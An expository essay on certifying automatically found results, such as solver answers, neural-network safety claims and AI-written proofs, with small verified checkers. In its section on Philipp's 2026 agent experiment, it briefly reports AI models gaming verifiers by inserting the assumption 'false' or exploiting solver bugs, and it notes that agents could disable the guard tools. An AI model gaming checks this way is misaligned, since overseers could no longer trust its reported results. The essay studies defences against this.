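# Certifying safety properties found by automated search without trusting the search

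## Finding a result and justifying it

In computing, to certify a result is to provide it with evidence that someone else can check. Certification matters most when a complicated process produced the result, and engineers increasingly rely on such processes. For example, a solver searches the possible assignments of a logical formula, a training run adjusts a neural network's weights to reduce its errors, and an evolutionary algorithm or AI agent generates candidates and keeps the better ones. Here, "search" means any automated process like these that produces a candidate result. Sometimes the result is a claim that a system is safe, and the people who must act on the claim usually did not write the search and cannot practically inspect it.

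Suppose that a neural network in an insulin pump uses a patient's glucose readings to set the next dose. A separate program analyses the trained network and reports that the dose never exceeds ten units for any reading in the permitted range. A regulator distrusts the program. Running it again would repeat any mistake it contains, studying its source code might take months, and testing a few thousand readings on the pump would leave the rest untested. What could the manufacturer provide that would let the regulator accept the result without having to trust the program?

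### Certificates and checkers

The usual way to justify a claim found by search is to supply a certificate with it, an object that lets someone else check the claim without repeating the search. The checker is the program or procedure that accepts or rejects the certificate.

Sorting is a simple example. A sorting program takes a list such as (30, 10, 20) and returns (10, 20, 30). The output must be in order and contain exactly the numbers in the input. Checking the order takes one pass through the list, but checking that no number is missing is, without help, about as hard as sorting. In *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, Namjoshi and Zuck (2025) therefore have the sorting program record where each number came from. Here the record is (2, 3, 1), because 10 was second in the input, 20 was third and 30 was first. With that record, a checker needs only one more pass to confirm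 that every entry matches and that no position occurs twice. The check doesn't depend on how the program sorted the list, so the same short checker works for any sorting program that produces this record. Namjoshi and Zuck formally verified their checker with a proof assistant, a tool for building and checking formal proofs.

Their general definition starts from a set X of inputs, a set Y of outputs and a specification ψ, the set of pairs (x, y) in which y is a correct output for x. The checker is a function V that takes an input, an output and a certificate w, and returns true or false. It is sound if (x, y) belongs to ψ whenever V(x, y, w) is true, so that it never accepts a certificate for a false claim. Soundness allows the regulator to ignore the search, because no search, however long or clever, can find a w that V accepts for a wrong output. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since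 a checker that rejects everything is sound. The scheme is complete if every correct pair has some w that V accepts. More generally, a method is complete if it can establish every true claim of the kind it handles.

The regulator must still trust the checker, the compiler that translated the checker into machine code, and the specification. These form the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted claim to be true. Certificates can make it much smaller. Production compilers are very large (GCC, a widely used one, has more than ten million lines), and Nokia's *Self Certifying Compilers* (2019) estimates that certificates for common optimisations cut the trusted code from a few million lines to a few thousand. Certificates also save labour. Namjoshi and Zuck compare two ways of treating a compiler transformation of about 1,000 lines. Proving it correct for every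 program took roughly 10,000 lines of proof and more than a person-year, while making it emit certificates took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks. The certificates guarantee less, however, because they cover only the compilations that someone actually runs.

The trusted base depends partly on what the reader already accepts. A program can certify that a graph cannot be drawn on paper without crossing lines by identifying one of two forbidden patterns in it. This convinces only a reader who accepts Kuratowski's theorem, by which a graph cannot be drawn without crossings exactly when it contains one of these patterns.

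The specification is the hardest part to shrink. It is the formal statement that someone proves, which may differ from what people want to be true. For the pump, it is "the dose never exceeds ten units", but ten units may be harmless to one patient and deadly to another. No checker can show that the specification captures what people want. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis open *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, an attack on the ambitions of program verification, with a challenge from the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asks how anyone would show that a precise definition of correctness matches his intuitive feeling for it. Namjoshi and Zuck leave a version of this problem open for machine learning, where the specification is often imprecise or incomplete.

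### What would justify which claim

What the manufacturer has to supply depends on the form of the claim. Suppose the overnight analysis had found a fault and printed a reading that leads to a dose of fourteen units. That is an existence claim, and the reading is its certificate, because the regulator can feed it to the network and check the dose without trusting the source of the reading.

"No reading in the permitted range leads to an overdose" is a universal claim. One counterexample refutes it, but successful trials establish it only if they cover the whole range, and the ranges are large. A network with ten inputs of eight bits each has 2⁸⁰ possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 38 million years, so a claim about all of them needs a proof. McCarthy (1985), in *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs*, called the custom of checking programs by trying examples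 a disgrace and likened it to verifying a theorem by substituting numbers.

A proof turns the universal claim into an existence claim. The statement about the pump covers 2⁸⁰ readings, whereas "this text is a proof of it" concerns one finite text that a checker can go through step by step. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, draw the same contrast for mathematics in general, where discovering a proof involves an unbounded search and verifying one does not. They also recall the long-known limit that some true statements of arithmetic will have no proof, whatever consistent axioms a checker works from.

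Claims about a rate need different evidence. Whether "fewer than one reading in ten thousand leads to an overdose" is true depends on how often patients produce each reading, which nobody can learn by analysing the network's weights. The regulator could instead draw 30,000 readings at random from real use and check whether any leads to an overdose. If the true rate were one in ten thousand or more, the chance of finding no overdoses would be less than five per cent. This calculation holds only if the test data had no influence on which network the search selected.

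### Discovery and justification in the philosophy of science

Hans Reichenbach made a similar distinction in philosophy in 1938, when he coined the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification". According to Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, the purpose of the distinction is to separate how scientific theories actually develop from their rational reconstructions. Karl Popper made the separation sharper. He wrote that how a new idea occurs to a person may interest psychologists, but the logic of knowledge concerns only whether the resulting statement can be justified and withstand testing.

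According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton described methods meant to both find knowledge and justify it. A scientist who followed Bacon's procedure of tables and experiments thereby had good grounds for the conclusion. In the nineteenth century, scientists increasingly judged a hypothesis by its consequences rather than by its origin. A regulator who approves the pump because the manufacturer used a reputable analysis program is reasoning in Bacon's way, while one who asks for a certificate is closer to Popper.

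The best-known objection came from Norwood Russell Hanson, who held in the 1950s that discovery has a logic of its own. On his account, a scientist meets surprising phenomena, notices that they would be unsurprising if a certain type of hypothesis were true, and so has good reason to work out a hypothesis of that type. If he was right, scientists have reasons to favor some types of hypothesis well before testing begins, and finding and justifying are not cleanly separate stages. Thomas Kuhn's history of oxygen also suggests this. Scheele and Priestley each isolated the gas, Lavoisier reinterpreted it, and Kuhn would say only that nobody had discovered oxygen before 1774 and that somebody had by 1777. It is hard to say when in those years the finding ended and the appraising began.

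Hanson's own argument has held up poorly. Many hypotheses can explain the same surprising facts, so his schema supports too many of them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that he got the history of his main example, Kepler's discovery of the orbit of Mars, wrong. Leplin objects that critics like Hanson misunderstand what the distinction between discovery and justification excludes. Leplin argues that descriptions of how scientists actually evaluate ideas also belong to discovery, and that justification concerns only the approval an idea deserves. Schickore, in *Genres of justification*, finds philosophers still divided over whether the distinction is indispensable, irrelevant or harmful.

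Certification depends on a weaker claim than Popper's, namely that some claims have a justification a person can check without knowing where it came from. Formal proofs meet this condition, since a valid proof found by luck is still valid, and neither Hanson nor Kuhn gives a reason to doubt this. Test results meet it less easily. A pump's passing a trial is weaker evidence if the manufacturer tried a thousand networks and kept the one that passed. The critics' objection therefore has some force for claims about rates, and the evidence for those claims should include the history of the search.

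### Duede's argument about opaque networks

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies the old distinction between finding a result and justifying it to machine learning. Philosophers had been arguing that neural networks are too opaque to justify much, while scientists were announcing breakthroughs made with them. A network is opaque when nobody can work out the rules that take it from inputs to outputs, even though every weight can be read. Duede argues that opacity is a problem only when researchers present the network's output as the finding. They can instead use the output to decide which hypothesis to investigate, and then justify the hypothesis by other means.

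His first case comes from knot theory. Mathematicians describe knots by geometric quantities and by algebraic ones, and some suspected a link between the two without being able to state it. A team trained a network to predict one algebraic quantity, the signature σ, from the geometric ones. Its accuracy was about 78 per cent, where chance would have given 25. By measuring how strongly the network's error responded to each input, the researchers narrowed the field to three numbers, which describe two geometric "translations", μ and λ. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the natural slope Re(λ/μ), and conjectured how it relates to the signature. Knots that they constructed as hard cases broke the first version. The repaired version is a theorem: there is a constant c such that for every hyperbolic knot K

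|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

where vol and inj are the volume and the injectivity radius of the space around the knot. This is a universal claim about infinitely many knots, and it has a proof in which the network does not appear. Duede considers the objection that measuring the network's response to its inputs was already a way of looking inside it. He replies that the team could have found the same three numbers, more slowly, by trying out combinations of inputs.

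The other case concerns where earthquake aftershocks strike. The best existing theory scored 0.583 on AUC, a standard measure of ranking accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. A network trained on past earthquakes scored 0.85, so a better theory was evidently possible. The researchers compared the network's forecasts with maps generated from known physical quantities. Three quantities, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Geophysicists had not considered these three relevant. Duede holds that the revised theory is justified independently of the network, because it fits first principles, helps to explain aftershocks and predicts them better than the old theory did.

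The knot case supports his argument more strongly than the aftershock case, because anyone can check the proof regardless of how it was found. The case for the aftershock theory rests partly on its better predictions, which have to be checked against data, and the researchers picked the theory's ingredients by searching for a match with a network trained on earthquake records. Separating finding from justifying therefore depends on keeping some earthquakes out of the search.

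The pump case differs further because the claim is about the network itself and so must refer to it. The justification can still leave out the program that found the proof. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, work out when this is legitimate. They imagine a network that has learned to tell which graphs can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbours match, and that has never yet made an error. Its verdict that 1,834 new graphs are all colourable gives only inductive support, since nobody knows what procedure produced the verdict. But they hold that if an opaque system writes out a proof, and a transparent checker that mechanises ordinary human proof-checking accepts it, people can come to know the theorem, even when the proof is far too long for anyone to survey.

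### Whether checking is easier than finding

This approach helps only if checking is much easier than searching. The standard argument that it is easier comes from complexity theory. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate whose length and checking time grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. One example is deciding whether a system of equations over true-or-false variables has a solution, which may take a long time to find but can be checked quickly by substitution. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which means that for some of these problems no method finds answers as efficiently as a checker confirms them. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives sudoku as an everyday example and thinks the asymmetry is becoming one of the most important ideas in AI, now that reinforcement learning works generally.

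Wentworth, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, objects that the argument rests on a biased selection of problems. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture compares finding with checking only where checking is easy. His counterexample is the halting problem. It is trivial to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a given program will halt. This matters to him because people hope to delegate work to AI systems. In his later post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that his main disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano is over how easy it is to verify solutions, and that if verification were generally easy, delegation would be workable in some deep sense.

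Several people who commented on Wentworth's halting example replied that the recipient does not have to judge every program they are sent. Suppose someone claims to have written a program that halts, and sends one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops when it finds one. The recipient can say "try again". Another commenter said that verifying an answer in complexity theory means checking a certificate, or proof, of that answer, and that the sender has supplied none. If the sender then adds a proof that is too hard to follow, the recipient can reject that too.

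A more technical reply was that checking an answer can never be harder than finding it, because a checker can always accept an empty certificate and rerun the method that found the answer. This is right about the amount of computation needed, but it doesn't help the regulator, who wanted a certificate to avoid relying on that method.

Wentworth answered that the danger comes from adversaries. A checker must handle every input, and someone optimising against it will look for cases that fool both the checker and the person behind it. He argued that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. His opponent granted this for arbitrary software but thought it mattered less than it seems, because once somebody claims to have found a specific vulnerability, others can usually confirm it quickly. In entries to a contest for deceptively malicious C code, he had found the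 tricks easy to recognise after someone pointed them out. A third participant asked what this achieves, since an AI system that points out faults one by one for people to repair still gives them no grounds to believe that none remain.

Much of this exchange compares different kinds of claim. "Here is a vulnerability" is an existence claim and "there is no vulnerability" is a universal one, so both sides can be right about their own examples. The worry about adversaries is serious when a person judges by eye or when the checker has a flaw. It does not apply to a sound checker, because soundness covers every certificate anyone could construct, including those built to deceive. An adversary has to attack the trusted base instead, by finding a bug in the checker or a specification that permits something harmful.

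### The price of refusing

Rejecting any claim that lacks a usable certificate protects the recipient but leaves some true claims uncertified. For example, Namjoshi and Zuck describe the number of steps a program takes as a natural certificate that it halts. The checker runs the program for that many steps and sees whether it has stopped. The scheme is sound, and it is complete because every halting program has such a number. But no algorithm can both compute the number for every halting program and recognise the programs that have none. The number can also be so large that the checker would not finish in anyone's lifetime.

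Any sound checker for the claim "this program never halts" must leave out some programs that do run forever. If a checker were both sound and complete, one could find out whether any given program halts by running it while trying every possible certificate in order of length. Eventually, either the program would halt or the checker would accept a certificate. This would decide the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

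The pump's network has finitely many inputs, so in principle every true safety claim about it has a certificate. A table listing the dose for each of the 2⁸⁰ possible readings would suffice, but it would be too long for anyone to check. Whether a shorter certificate exists depends on the network, and some trained networks may have none.

Producers can respond by building things that are easy to certify. The commenter who would send back obscure programs said that when he wants a program that halts, he writes one that obviously does. Similarly, most websites accept only a restricted notation such as Markdown from their users, because it is hard to verify that arbitrary HTML is harmless. The users give up whatever it cannot express. A pump manufacturer might likewise have to give up a more accurate network for one whose safety it can prove. If it submits the accurate network anyway and the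 checker rejects it, the regulator still does not know whether that pump is dangerous.

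## Solver answers that come with checkable proofs

A solver is a program that takes a set of logical constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or reports that none exist. To check the insulin pump, an engineer could write constraints that mean "the reading is in the permitted range and the dose is above ten units". If no values satisfy them, no permitted reading leads to an overdose. But solvers are large programs tuned for speed, and they sometimes give wrong answers. Many can now produce a proof of their answer that a much smaller program can check. Separating the search from the check works better here than anywhere else.

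### Programs that arrive with a proof

The idea of delivering software with a proof dates from the 1990s. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee proposed that an operating system publish a safety policy and run untrusted machine code only if it comes with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The usual alternative was a cryptographic signature, which shows who wrote the code, but Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* that trusted people also make mistakes, and some act maliciously.

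His main example is a short assembly-language function that adds up the integers in a list. The producer marks the loop with an invariant, a statement that holds at the start of every iteration. Here the invariant is that one register holds a valid list and another holds an integer. A simple algorithm computes one logical formula, the verification condition, from the code, the invariant and the policy. If the formula is provable, the code reads only memory it is allowed to read, and any result it returns is an integer. The producer has to find the proof, which may be slow and may need human help. The recipient recomputes the formula from the received code and checks that the attached proof proves it.

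The code and its proof need no protection in transit. Altering the code usually changes the formula to be proved, so the old proof fails the check. If the proof still passes, the altered code is also safe. The recipient has to trust only the checking procedure and the safety policy.

### Certifying algorithms

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began using certificates because some of their own software was wrong. In 1989 they started LEDA, a library of graph algorithms and data structures. Its first test for whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines rejected some graphs that can. From about 1995 they rewrote the library with certifying algorithms (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, 2019), which deliver a certificate with every output (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, *Certifying algorithms*, 2011). In slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn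 disclaims credit for the idea and traces it to al-Khwarizmi's work on multiplication.

The slides give a simple example of a program that decides whether the nodes of a graph can take two colours so that no neighbours match, and returns a short certificate with either answer. If the answer is yes, the certificate is the colouring. If the answer is no, the certificate is a closed loop with an odd number of nodes, since alternating two colours around such a loop always leaves two neighbours with the same colour.

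A harder example shows how much depends on the checker. A matching is a set of edges of which no two share a node, and the program claims that its matching M is as large as any in the graph. The certificate is a numerical label for each node, chosen so that every edge either touches a node labelled 1 or joins two nodes with the same label of 2 or more. If nᵢ nodes carry the label i, every matching N satisfies

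|N| ≤ n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …

The bound holds because each node labelled 1 can belong to only one edge of N, and a group of nᵢ nodes can contain at most nᵢ/2 edges that share no nodes. So if the number of edges in M equals the right-hand side, no matching is larger.

LEDA's checker for this certificate has about thirty lines, and its developers thought it was simple enough to be evidently correct. When they later tried to prove it correct, they found that it never tested whether the edges in M belong to the graph. Take three nodes in a row, a–b–c. Both edges share b, so the largest matching has one edge. But giving a and c the label 1 obeys the labelling rule and makes the bound 2, and the checker would have accepted a "matching" of two edges, one of which is not in the graph. Abdulaziz and colleagues report that no error had come to light in LEDA's graph algorithms for several years, despite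 heavy use. The gap would have mattered more if the certificates had come from someone trying to get a false claim accepted.

*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) proves the checker correct, as Namjoshi and Zuck did for sorting, and leaves the program that computed the output unverified. This avoids a lot of work. The team estimated that directly verifying LEDA's matching program, which has only 330 lines, would take several person-years.

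### Refuting a formula in two steps

The best-studied solvers handle Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, where every variable is either true or false. A SAT formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of its members to hold. For example, the clause x ∨ ¬y requires x to be true or y to be false.

"Satisfiable" means that a satisfying assignment exists, and the values the solver found are its certificate. "Unsatisfiable" means that none of the 2ⁿ assignments of n variables works, so the answer alone gives the reader nothing to check. Safety work usually depends on this second answer, because engineers ask the solver to find a violation and hope it fails. Philipp (2026) observes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that the strongest results of many security analyses take this form, such as "no attack path exists".

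He illustrates the remedy with four clauses:

1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

Each of the four possible assignments breaks one of them. With a hundred variables nobody could list the assignments, so a proof proceeds differently. It adds clauses that follow from the earlier ones until it reaches the empty clause, which has no members and therefore cannot hold. Each new clause comes with a hint, the numbers of the earlier clauses to use and the order in which to use them. Two steps are enough here:

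5. x (hint: 1, 2)
6. the empty clause (hint: 5, 3, 4)

To check step 5, the checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true. Clause 2 fails because it requires x to be true or y to be false, so x must be true. Step 6 needs no assumption. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and clause 4 fails, so no assignment satisfies the four clauses.

The checker only looks up the clauses in the hint. Each must fix the value of one more variable, until the last clause is false under those values. If the hint for step 5 had been 1, 3, the assumption that x is false would have satisfied clause 3, and the checker would have rejected the step. The format with hints is called LRAT. An older format, DRAT, omits them, so its checkers must search for the right clauses. Because an LRAT checker does no searching, it is small enough that several groups have proved one correct.

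The proofs can be long. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that, for formulas that encode the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes without sharing, the length of every proof by a closely related method grows exponentially with n. LRAT also permits clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones, as long as adding them cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Such clauses can make some of these proofs much shorter.

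### Evolving fast cryptographic code

The same arrangement can work for a search that has nothing to do with logic. Encrypted web traffic relies on arithmetic with very large numbers, and experts have often written these routines by hand in assembly language because compilers produced slower code. *CryptOpt*, by Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, replaces the experts with an evolutionary search. The search starts from a random translation of the routine into machine instructions and makes one change, either moving an operation or swapping an instruction for another with the same effect. It then times both versions on the actual processor and keeps the new one unless it is slower. Each run tries 200,000 changes, 1,000 on each of twenty starting programs and the other 180,000 on the best of them. Across ten processors, the resulting code was on average 1.74 times as fast as code compiled with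 GCC and 1.40 times as fast as code compiled with Clang.

The mutations should never change what the program computes, but a bug in the optimiser could cause them to. The team wrote a program that checks whether two programs are equivalent, and proved this checker correct in the proof assistant Coq instead of proving the optimiser correct. The checker compares the final assembly code with a source program from Fiat Cryptography, a compiler already proved correct. It goes through both programs with symbols in place of numbers and gives each intermediate value a node in a shared graph. Rewriting rules put every expression into a standard form, so that (a + b) + c and (b + c) + a receive the same node. If the outputs of the two programs have the same nodes, the programs agree on all inputs.

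The optimiser supplies only the assembly code, with no separate certificate. The checker needs no hints because the team designed it to recognise exactly the kinds of change the optimiser makes. Checking one routine took from a tenth of a second or less to about five minutes, depending on the cryptographic scheme. Producing and checking all eighteen routines took between 20 and 40 hours on each machine.

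Under the Coq theorem, if the inputs are in the right registers and the memory addresses are valid, the code produces the right outputs and leaves all other memory unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover running time, which matters because attackers can sometimes infer a secret key from how long a computation takes. Kuepper and colleagues argue that their code is safe from such attacks because the optimiser's mutations never make memory accesses or branches depend on secrets. Relying on that argument means trusting the search, although the checker does reject any program that contains a jump. The team also optimised a routine from a Bitcoin library, but couldn't use the checker on the result because they had no verified source program for that routine.

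Language models can take the place of random mutation. In *WHIEL* (Comer, Shen and colleagues, 2027), a language model proposes loop invariants for database programs, and conventional software tests them and returns feedback. The system solved 73 of 86 benchmark tasks with GPT-5.5, compared with 20 when the model was asked to write formal proofs directly. A separate component, which uses no language model, can then turn an accepted answer into a proof for the proof assistant Lean to check.

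### AI agents that build the checkers

In Philipp's November 2026 experiment, AI agents also wrote the checkers. Nearly all the agents ran Claude Opus 5.5. They wrote every proof and every line of code, and no human reviewed the proofs or the code. Philipp decided what to build and reviewed the specifications.

The usual way of checking AI-written code relies on a solver that can be wrong. Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs, translates a program and its specification into logical queries and passes them to a solver called z3. If z3 answers "unsatisfiable" to every query, Verus accepts the program. But z3 has had dozens of bugs that produced wrong answers, and an agent rewarded for passing Verus can earn reward by exploiting any of them. Agents have also found cruder methods. In one earlier project, a model learned to insert the assumption "false", which makes any statement provable.

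For most kinds of certificate, the agents first used the proof assistant Isabelle to define what an accepted certificate should establish, write the checking rules and prove them sound. Isabelle then generated a slow reference checker from those rules. Separate agents wrote a fast checker in Rust and verified it with Verus. They also modified z3 and another solver, clingo, to emit certificates. Once reviewers had approved a specification, software blocked the implementing agents from editing it. A different agent reran all the tests before any work went into the main version.

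Verus used z3 to verify the Rust checkers, which is circular because z3 is one of the programs they are meant to check. To address this, Philipp certified the answers z3 gave during that verification. He counted a certificate only if it also passed a checker generated by Isabelle, which depends on neither Verus nor z3.

All 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages passed. Two checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and the other 16, which involve arithmetic on individual bits, went through a chain with only one checker. The work took about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as Verus took to verify the same packages. The perfect score is less impressive because 3,533 of the queries came from verifying the three Rust checkers themselves, and the other 17 packages were examples from Philipp's tutorial or small programs that an agent wrote to explore Verus. He acknowledges that the result shows only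 that the certificate format covers the code he built it for.

An answer-set program is a list of rules, and clingo searches for sets of facts, called answer sets, that fit them. Security researchers have used such programs to look for attacks on communication protocols, where the lack of an answer set means that there is no attack, at least up to some bound. Philipp ran clingo 16,015 times. Of these runs, 322 used options that the proof format does not support, and 31 more produced no valid proof. Both checkers accepted the proofs from the remaining 15,662 runs. Fewer than half of the answers were answer sets, which anyone could have checked directly. The rest were claims that no answer set exists or that no better one exists, and these claims need a certificate.

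### Faults in the tools and a proof of the wrong problem

The experiment also found errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One checker, lrat-check, accepted a proof whose only step was the empty clause with no hint. It therefore accepted that the clauses x₁ ∨ x₂ and ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ contradict each other, though setting x₂ to true satisfies both. A related checker, drat-trim, read 010 as octal, so it mistook variable 10 for variable 8 and found a contradiction that was not in the formula. The solver z3 reported that a satisfiable problem about finite sets was unsatisfiable. Clasp, the solving engine inside clingo, reported a suboptimal answer as optimal. Philipp reported most of the faults to the tools' maintainers on 18 November, and the clasp maintainers fixed theirs within three days. His own checkers rejected all the bad certificates.

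An error in a solver called Sundance is more instructive, because the proof it produced was valid. Solver input can contain temporary assumptions that a later command withdraws. Philipp's test file adds the assumption x = 1, withdraws it, and then adds the assumption x = 2. The resulting constraints can be satisfied with x = 2, but Sundance ignored the withdrawal and kept both assumptions. It returned "unsatisfiable" with a correct proof that x cannot equal both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified LRAT checker correctly accepted the proof, because the clauses it received do contradict each other.

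A certificate of this kind proves something only about the problem as the solver interpreted it, which may differ from the problem in the original file. To rule out this error, a checker has to read the original file itself and confirm that each assumption in the proof is still in force there. The checkers that Philipp's agents wrote for z3 do this, but the parser, the code that reads the file, must then be trusted too. For the insulin pump, a regulator would have to check that the formula in the proof describes the network in the pump.

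This danger arose in the agents' own parsers. A reviewing agent constructed an input that two trusted programs split into symbols differently. One program confirmed that the query meant what Verus intended and the other confirmed that the query was unsatisfiable, but they had read different queries. The agents who wrote the code had seen all their tests pass.

### What the experiment left to trust

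Philipp also planted defects to find out which would get through. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, while the tools guarding the process had six gaps, which he then closed. The following parts remained in the trusted base:

| Still trusted | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The specifications | They fix what an accepted certificate means, and only review can show that they are right |
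| Isabelle's kernel, its code generator and the compilers | They check the soundness proofs and turn the checkers into machine code |
| The part of Verus that translates Rust into logic | Philipp knows of three bugs in it that let false statements pass |
| Most of the parsers | They determine which problem a certificate is about, and no human has read them |
| The code that prints the verdict | A fault there could print "verified" after a rejection |
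| The tools that guard the process | They run under the agents' own user account, so an agent could disable them |

Isabelle's kernel, the small part of the program that checks every proof step, can itself have bugs. The agents wrote more than 130,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, while humans were responsible for the specifications, which come to about 2,500 lines in Isabelle and about 2,500 more in the copies that Verus uses. A person therefore has much less to read, but 5,000 lines of formal definitions could still contain mistakes.

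The study has one author, and its agents came from one model family. Philipp calls a review independent when the reviewing agent worked in a separate session, but he notes that this does not make its errors independent. Two copies of a model may misread a standard in the same way. Such shared errors matter little for the soundness proofs, because Isabelle and Verus check those proofs by different means. They matter more for the specifications and parsers, where they could go unnoticed in every review. He suggests using a second model family for one checker in each pair.

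Anyone with the certificates and the checkers can repeat his checks, but readers have to take his word for how the agents behaved, including which reviews caught which mistakes. He describes a single run of a process that nobody can reproduce exactly, so readers can't tell from his account how often such mistakes occur.

### Proofs too long for anyone to read

Some certificates are enormous, such as the proof of almost 200 terabytes in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016). It shows that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². In the solver's input, each number has a variable that is true if the number belongs to the first group. Each triple yields two clauses that forbid all three numbers from being in the same group. For 3,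 4, 5, these are x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅ and ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅. A cluster with 800 processor cores took about two days to show that the clauses contradict each other. The team published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes from which anyone can reconstruct the proof.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check of the same result with a formally verified checker. The researchers split the problem into a million cases and solved them again, which took 508 days of processor time. Converting the proofs into a more detailed format took 871 days, and checking them took 2,608. Checking took about five times as long as solving, though people usually expect checking a certificate to be faster. The benefit was that the conversion did not have to be trusted. It used a modified version of drat-trim, the program in which Philipp later found the octal error, but a mistake in the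 conversion could not have made the verified checker accept a false proof, only reject the proof it was given.

No person could read even a small part of such a proof, and philosophers were arguing about whether that matters long before this proof existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to work through well over a thousand cases. Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and be convinced, and that nobody had surveyed Appel and Haken's. He argued that anyone who accepts the theorem relies on a kind of experiment with a machine and so has changed what "proof" means, though he did not claim that the theorem was false.

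Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one, so the computer changed only the means of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that relying on experience was nothing new, since a mathematician who accepts a long hand calculation also assumes that whoever did it was careful. Duede and Davey similarly hold that a transparent checker can give people knowledge of theorems whose proofs they could never read.

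Teller seems right about what makes something a proof, but Tymoczko identified a real dependence on machines. A reader's confidence in the Pythagorean result still depends on machines having worked correctly, though readers now have to take less on trust than they did in 1979. Appel and Haken's readers had to trust the programs that worked through the cases. A reader of the Pythagorean proof can ignore the solver, study a checker that has its own correctness proof, and repeat the check on different hardware.

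DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis made a related complaint in the same year as Tymoczko, arguing that mathematicians come to believe theorems because colleagues read, teach and reuse the proofs, and that nobody will do this for the long, tedious proofs that programs require. A checker can get that kind of attention because it is short and many people use it. But drat-trim and lrat-check still accepted false proofs after years of wide use, including by experts. Someone had already reported the fault in lrat-check and proposed a fix before Philipp came across it. LEDA's matching checker, which is only thirty lines long, also had a flaw until someone tried to prove it correct.

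## A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted

Even the checkers that Philipp's agents proved correct depended on the kernel of a proof assistant. In July 2026, a flaw became public in the kernel of Lean, a proof assistant whose editor extensions have more than 250,000 installations (Lean, 2026). The kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and so did a second checker written by a different programmer.

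The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure applied repeatedly to a positive whole number, which is halved if it is even and otherwise tripled and increased by one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually reaches 1. A disproof has to show that some number never does. Naming the number would usually not be enough, because someone could follow its sequence for a billion steps and still not know whether it later reaches 1, unless the sequence returned to an earlier value. So a claimed disproof needs a proof that readers can check.

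### What the kernel, nanoda and comparator do

People and AI systems write Lean proofs in a convenient notation, often using tactics, which are small programs that fill in steps. Lean's front end expands the proof into a long expression that makes every step explicit. The kernel then checks that the expression obeys the rules of Lean's logic. A faulty tactic should be harmless, because the kernel rejects any expression that breaks those rules. Users can also write metaprograms, which change how the front end works or send definitions straight to the kernel.

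An independent kernel is a separate program that checks the same expressions. The main one for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, whereas the official kernel is in C++. If one programmer forgets a check, the other may have remembered it.

Lean's *Comparator* protects against a dishonest sender, who might hide code in a proof file to alter the theorem or attack the reader's computer. The reader writes the theorem in a trusted file without a proof, and the sender supplies a file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator's documentation explains that the tool builds the sender's file in a sandbox, which limits what the file's code can do, and exports the result as plain data. The tool then checks that the two theorems match, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts it. The reader can also have a second kernel, nanoda, check the proof, and then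 has to assume only that at least one of the two kernels is correct. Lean's manual calls Comparator with external checkers the "gold standard" for proofs that may be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

### From the disproof to the fix

skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from a postmortem published by Lean's developers. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. It contained no "sorry", the keyword that marks a missing proof in Lean. The official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it.

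On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, a statement that no consistent system can prove. Every statement follows from False, so the same trick could also have "proved" the Collatz conjecture. The developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report and released it the same day.

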